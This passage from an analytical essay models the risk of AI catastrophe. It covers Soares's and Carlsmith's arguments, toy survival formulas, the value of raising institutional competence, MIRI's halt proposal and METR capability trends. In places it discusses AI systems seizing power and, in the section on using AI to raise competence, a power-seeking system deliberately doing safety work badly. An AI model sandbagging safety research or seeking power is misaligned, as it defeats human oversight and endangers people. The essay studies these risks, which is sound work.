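This is a fair defense of the headline figure but not of the ordinary average, which nearly doubles. The headline figure is a geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low values pull down sharply. A third reader argued that the headline figure is the wrong number for deciding what to bet. For example, a game might pay if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or one that lands heads 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, and someone who played many times, with a new pair of coins each time, would win 25 percent of the games. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. Most of the gap between 17.3 and 1.6 percent comes from this choice of average, and the rest comes from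 ignoring the correlation.

The reader who proposed the test also asked what the correlation represents. If it comes from errors of reasoning, such as those caused by a gloomy temperament, mixing people's answers may cancel it out. If it reflects how the situation really works, mixing the answers destroys information. We can't tell which is true from Aida's and Bjorn's answers alone.

Because Bates's list describes a catastrophe, keeping the correlation raises the estimated risk. Soares's list describes survival, so the same correlation raises the estimated chance that humanity survives.

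### Model error and the 90 percent estimate

Soares allowed that his model could be wrong about more than competence, and he had told Carlsmith in 2021 that most of his hope came from surprises he had not thought of. Such surprises add to the chance of survival separately from competence, so a forecaster can put the risk above 90 percent only if both add little.

Let m be the probability that the forecaster's picture is wrong in some way that the earlier formula leaves out, and r the chance that humanity survives if it is. As before, s and t are the chances that a competent and a low-competence world survive. Then:

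Survival = m·r + (1 − m)·(h·s + (1 − h)·t)

Easy alignment and lucky overreactions already count toward t, so m should not include them again. The table shows the risk of catastrophe for illustrative values of 80 percent for s, 2 percent for t and 60 percent for r.

| Chance that the picture is wrong (m) | Risk if h is 2% | Risk if h is 5% | Risk if h is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
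| 5% | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| 20% | 85% | 83% | 80% |

A pessimist who is almost certain that the world is incompetent still ends up with a risk estimate below 90 percent after allowing a one-in-five chance that this picture is mistaken. If r, the chance of survival when the picture is mistaken, is 60 percent, then m, the chance that it is mistaken, only has to reach 17 percent to bring the overall chance of survival to 10 percent, even if nothing else could save humanity.

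The pessimist can reply that r should be much lower than 60 percent. A rocket seldom flies better than planned because its engineer misunderstood it, and errors in a theory of AI may likewise make things worse. Soares expected some catastrophes that Carlsmith's premises don't cover, mainly because somebody might deploy a dangerous system unintentionally. If h is 5 percent and m is 20 percent, lowering r to 20 percent brings the risk back up to 91 percent. With the same h and m, the risk stays above 90 percent only if r is below about 26 percent. A pessimist who puts the risk that high must therefore believe that humanity would probably be lost even if the theory behind the forecast were wrong.

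A sceptic can answer that this depends on which part of the theory is wrong. Carlsmith told Soares he saw some chance that the usual view of AI systems, as something like rational agents maximizing a goal, is misguided. Much of the case for catastrophe depends on that view. If it is false, the main reason to expect AI to seize power disappears, and the danger may be closer to that of other new technologies, all of which humanity has survived. The rocket comparison fits a mistake about engineering details better than a mistake about whether there is a special danger.

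The pessimist can also argue that their own errors may be correlated, just as safeguard failures may be. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance that the pessimist is wrong about competence and an 8 percent chance that they are wrong about the rest of the picture, and that humanity survives if they are wrong about either. If the two errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 15.4 percent, and the risk is about 85 percent. But someone who misjudges society may well misjudge AI for the same reason. If the errors always occur together, the chance of at least one is only 8 percent, and the risk is 92 percent.

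That defense makes the forecast depend on a single judgment, since the pessimist must now be 92 percent sure of one picture of the world. A sceptic can point out that other careful people don't share it. In 2023 a group of superforecasters considered Carlsmith's six premises and put the chance that all were true by 2070 at 1 percent, compared with 5 percent in his original report. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, but their estimate made him somewhat more doubtful of his own reasoning.

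The superforecasters' answers may have a shared source of error too. The tournament's results showed that superforecasters had been especially slow to expect progress in AI. If they all relied on the same habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. The pessimist can fairly discount their agreement for this reason, but must then also discount agreement among MIRI researchers, who have discussed the problem together for years and are not independent either.

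## Could competence rise in time, and what would that be worth?

People may be able to raise h, the probability of a competent world, as well as estimate it. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, named a rapid rise in competence about AI as the one variable he knew of that could overturn his argument. One reader of the essay concluded that people should try to make humanity more competent at everything that affects how AI turns out, including policy, development, deployment and coordination. The reader would have called this pretty much impossible in other times, but expected progress towards very capable AI to improve people's ability to reason, weigh evidence and plan, which made the task "only very hard".

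The reader also guessed that Soares might disagree because an AI system that plans well enough to transform institutions might be dangerous for that very ability, and because a better public debate would not stop every reckless developer. Another reader thought the critical question was how much time would pass between AI becoming able to improve institutions dramatically and AI becoming able to destroy humanity. This reader found it hard to imagine large institutions changing in less than about three years, even with AI's help. If the gap is shorter than that, raising competence is not a workable route to safety.

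### What one more point of h is worth

In the earlier example of ten requirements, a competent world meets each one 99 percent of the time and a low-competence world 30 percent of the time. With h at 20 percent, the chance of survival is 18.1 percent. Raising h by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the difference between the two worlds' chances:

0.01 × (0.99¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰) = 0.9 percentage points

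Now suppose that people guarantee one requirement in both worlds instead, for example by making it impossible to steal a leading developer's technology. Nine requirements remain, and the chance of survival becomes:

0.2 × 0.99⁹ + 0.8 × 0.3⁹ = 18.3 percent

The guarantee adds only 0.2 points, because a competent world would almost certainly have met that requirement anyway, and a low-competence world will almost certainly fail at least one of the other nine.

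Someone who treated the requirements as independent would calculate that the guarantee more than doubles the chance of survival, from 0.026 to 0.059 percent. If the requirements share a cause, guarantees achieve little until people have secured nearly all of them. Five guarantees raise the chance of survival to 19.2 percent, eight to 26.8 percent and nine to 43.8 percent.

These figures compare benefits but leave out costs. Raising h from 20 to 21 percent would mean turning one low-competence world in 80 into a competent one, and nobody knows what that would take. Protecting a company's computers is a much better-defined task, and it is the better use of money if it costs less than about a fifth as much as raising h by one point.

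The comparison also assumes that every requirement depends on competence. If one of the ten has a 10 percent chance of being met in either world, the chance of survival is 1.8 percent. Guaranteeing that requirement would add 16 points, while raising h by another point would add less than 0.1. A pessimist who thinks there is one very hard technical obstacle therefore has good reason to work on it and leave institutions to others.

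If safeguards can replace each other, guaranteeing one of them may be worth more than a point of h, even when they all depend on competence. In the table, the chances for each world stay the same and only the number of successes humanity needs changes.

| Humanity survives if it meets | Gain from one more point of h | Gain from guaranteeing one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
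| at least 9 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| at least 7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| at least 5 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| at least 1 | 0.03 | 2.3 |

Raising h by a point is worth more than guaranteeing one safeguard if humanity needs eight or more successes, but less if it needs seven or fewer. The more Soares's requirements can substitute for one another, the stronger the case for concentrating on making one safeguard reliable.

### Using AI to raise competence

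Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), develops the first reader's hope. He wants people to use the labor of advanced AI systems to improve civilization's competence at handling the alignment problem, without waiting for human researchers to make radical progress on alignment. He worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the work further. He proposes strengthening a competing loop, in which safe systems improve alignment research, risk assessment and the ability to hold back AI development, making it safe to use somewhat stronger systems.

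He considers automated alignment research the most important use, but several others bear more directly on institutions. AI systems could forecast the consequences of a development, which would help a cautious company or government see what it was risking. They could negotiate, find deals that both sides prefer to a race, and design ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promises. They could also help governments write better regulations and help inspectors check data centers without exposing commercial secrets.

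Forecasting is the easiest of these to test. Developers can compare a system's forecasts with what happened, then use the results to train it and to decide how far to trust it. Advice on a treaty that might prevent a catastrophe is much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened without the treaty. Even an accurate forecast may achieve nothing if the official who receives it has no incentive to act on it.

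The plan works best in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve civilization's competence radically but still unable to disempower humanity. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, he suggests, they may get the most from slowing it at that stage, because the AI systems could help. But he admits that a plan to race to that point and then slow down invites doubt about whether anyone will slow down. An earlier slowdown might also make later ones easier by giving governments practice.

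The sweet spot may not exist. Carlsmith considers the possibility that any system able to transform institutions could also overpower them, the first worry the reader attributed to Soares. The sweet spot may also exist but be too brief to matter. Carlsmith notes that it might start earlier for some tasks than for others, so AI may be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research.

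Even within the sweet spot, people have to get useful work out of the systems. They may not be able to tell good safety research from bad, and a system that wants power could deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well. In both cases, AI labor would help least where humans are already least able to judge the results. A low-competence world would probably also spend most of its AI labor on products and on building stronger systems. Carlsmith lists this underinvestment in safety research among the practical problems, and it means his proposal partly depends on the competence it is supposed to supply.

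### What if the main lack is political will?

AI labor can help people who want to restrain AI work out how to do it, but it is less clear what it can do when people already know how and don't want to. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith doubted that AI labor alone would do much for a global pause if governments could already arrange one and lacked only the will. He qualified this in a footnote, saying that AI labor could still make a meaningful difference by improving understanding of the risks and finding better ways to reach and enforce agreements.

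Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. He thinks large amounts of AI labor may do less to advance restraint than to advance technical research, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. But he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to affect people's lives and evidence of the dangers accumulates. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

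He also argues that restraint may need less selflessness than people assume. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it, 60 percent if your rival builds it first, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If your rival races, you have a reason to race too. If your rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so holding back may be the better choice even for a selfish government.

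Either pattern can therefore be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. Pessimism about competence can do harm, because a government that expects recklessness abroad has a reason to be reckless itself. But if two governments came to believe each other, h could rise quickly without slow reform of institutions. Carlsmith warns that the argument fails if a leader thinks the danger is imaginary, because that leader will race whatever the rival does.

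### A halt, followed by smarter people

Soares and Yudkowsky want to raise competence by another route. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they believe humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds, for example by uploading (running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer), and have the resulting smarter people work on the problem. Since that would take a long time, a global halt to AI development has to come first. MIRI has worked towards a halt, and in 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

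*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares today's alignment research to alchemy. Alchemists often believed they had learned to turn lead into gold, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are similarly unable to tell whether they have a solution. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Unlike AI systems, they would also start with ordinary human motives.

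Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancing human intelligence would work, and they recommend exploring other approaches too. They also say it cannot be done during an AI race, because the enhanced researchers might need years or decades. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, adds that smarter people might design better policies, treaties and social norms even if they could not solve alignment. Enhancement could then raise general competence as well as technical skill.

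*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of extinction. Its premises are that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to invent superintelligence. Smarter people could invent it sooner, so the argument is more convincing during a halt that prevents them from doing so.

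Carlsmith doubts that human motives are reassuring enough for this plan. He thinks people are comfortable with each other largely because society limits what any individual can do, and history gives little reason to expect people to routinely refuse power they could easily seize. Enhanced people who could take over might therefore need watching too.

The halt and the enhancement are worth more together than apart. Suppose that only a competent world can stop the race, that it then has a 30 percent chance of survival without enhancement and an 80 percent chance with it, and that other worlds never survive. If h, the chance that our world is competent, is 20 percent, enhancement raises the overall chance of survival from 6 to 16 percent. Each extra percentage point of h also adds 0.8 points to the chance of survival with enhancement, compared with 0.3 without it. But enhancement does nothing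 for a world that cannot stop the race, and Soares thinks ours probably can't.

Yudkowsky wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough for this civilization to solve alignment, because it cannot distinguish real alignment research from bogus research. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update objected that if he is right, policymakers can't tell that he is right. Yudkowsky could reply that halting AI development requires less understanding than solving alignment, since a government can stop a project because nobody can show that it is safe. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the whole plan depend on governments becoming cautious before they can settle the technical argument.

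A halt also has drawbacks, because it delays the benefits of safe AI and leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure reflects existential threats such as engineered pandemics, and the higher one the deaths that safe superintelligence might prevent among people now alive. In the ten-requirement example, a halt during which h rose by one point a year would cut the risk by 0.9 points a year, before counting any progress on alignment.

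### Whether institutions will have three years

The reader who asked for at least three years wrote in 2022, and AI progress has since sped up. METR studied internal data from Anthropic and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research, the feedback loop that worries Carlsmith.

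METR also measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If the trend lasted three years, ten doublings would increase the length about a thousandfold, to roughly 14 years of full-time work, in the time it took a large institution to complete one major reform.

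In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right, a thousandfold rise in METR's measure need not transform the world in three years, and governments may have longer to adapt than one would infer from the measure.

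METR's results don't contradict this, since a model can master a task long before a ministry or hospital uses it. But slow adoption gives less protection against the danger Soares has in mind, because a misaligned system inside an AI company could try to seize power before other organizations adopted it. Slow adoption would also delay the benefits of Carlsmith's proposal, because governments that take years to adopt new software will take years to adopt AI forecasters and negotiators.

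Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. AI labor may therefore help first with secure software and short-term forecasts, and only later with judging alignment solutions or settling disputes between rival states. AI research itself contains many checkable tasks, so tools for building stronger systems could arrive before tools that help institutions control them. Carlsmith lists this possibility among his practical worries.

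The value of any reform therefore depends on whether it takes effect before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a reform would raise h from 20 to 40 percent in the ten-requirement example, but takes three years. If dangerous systems were certain to arrive after that, the reform would add 18 percentage points to the chance of survival. If there is only a 30 percent chance that they will arrive after that, it adds about 5 points. Restrictions on AI development that raised this chance to 60 percent would double the reform's value, even if they did nothing else to make AI safer.
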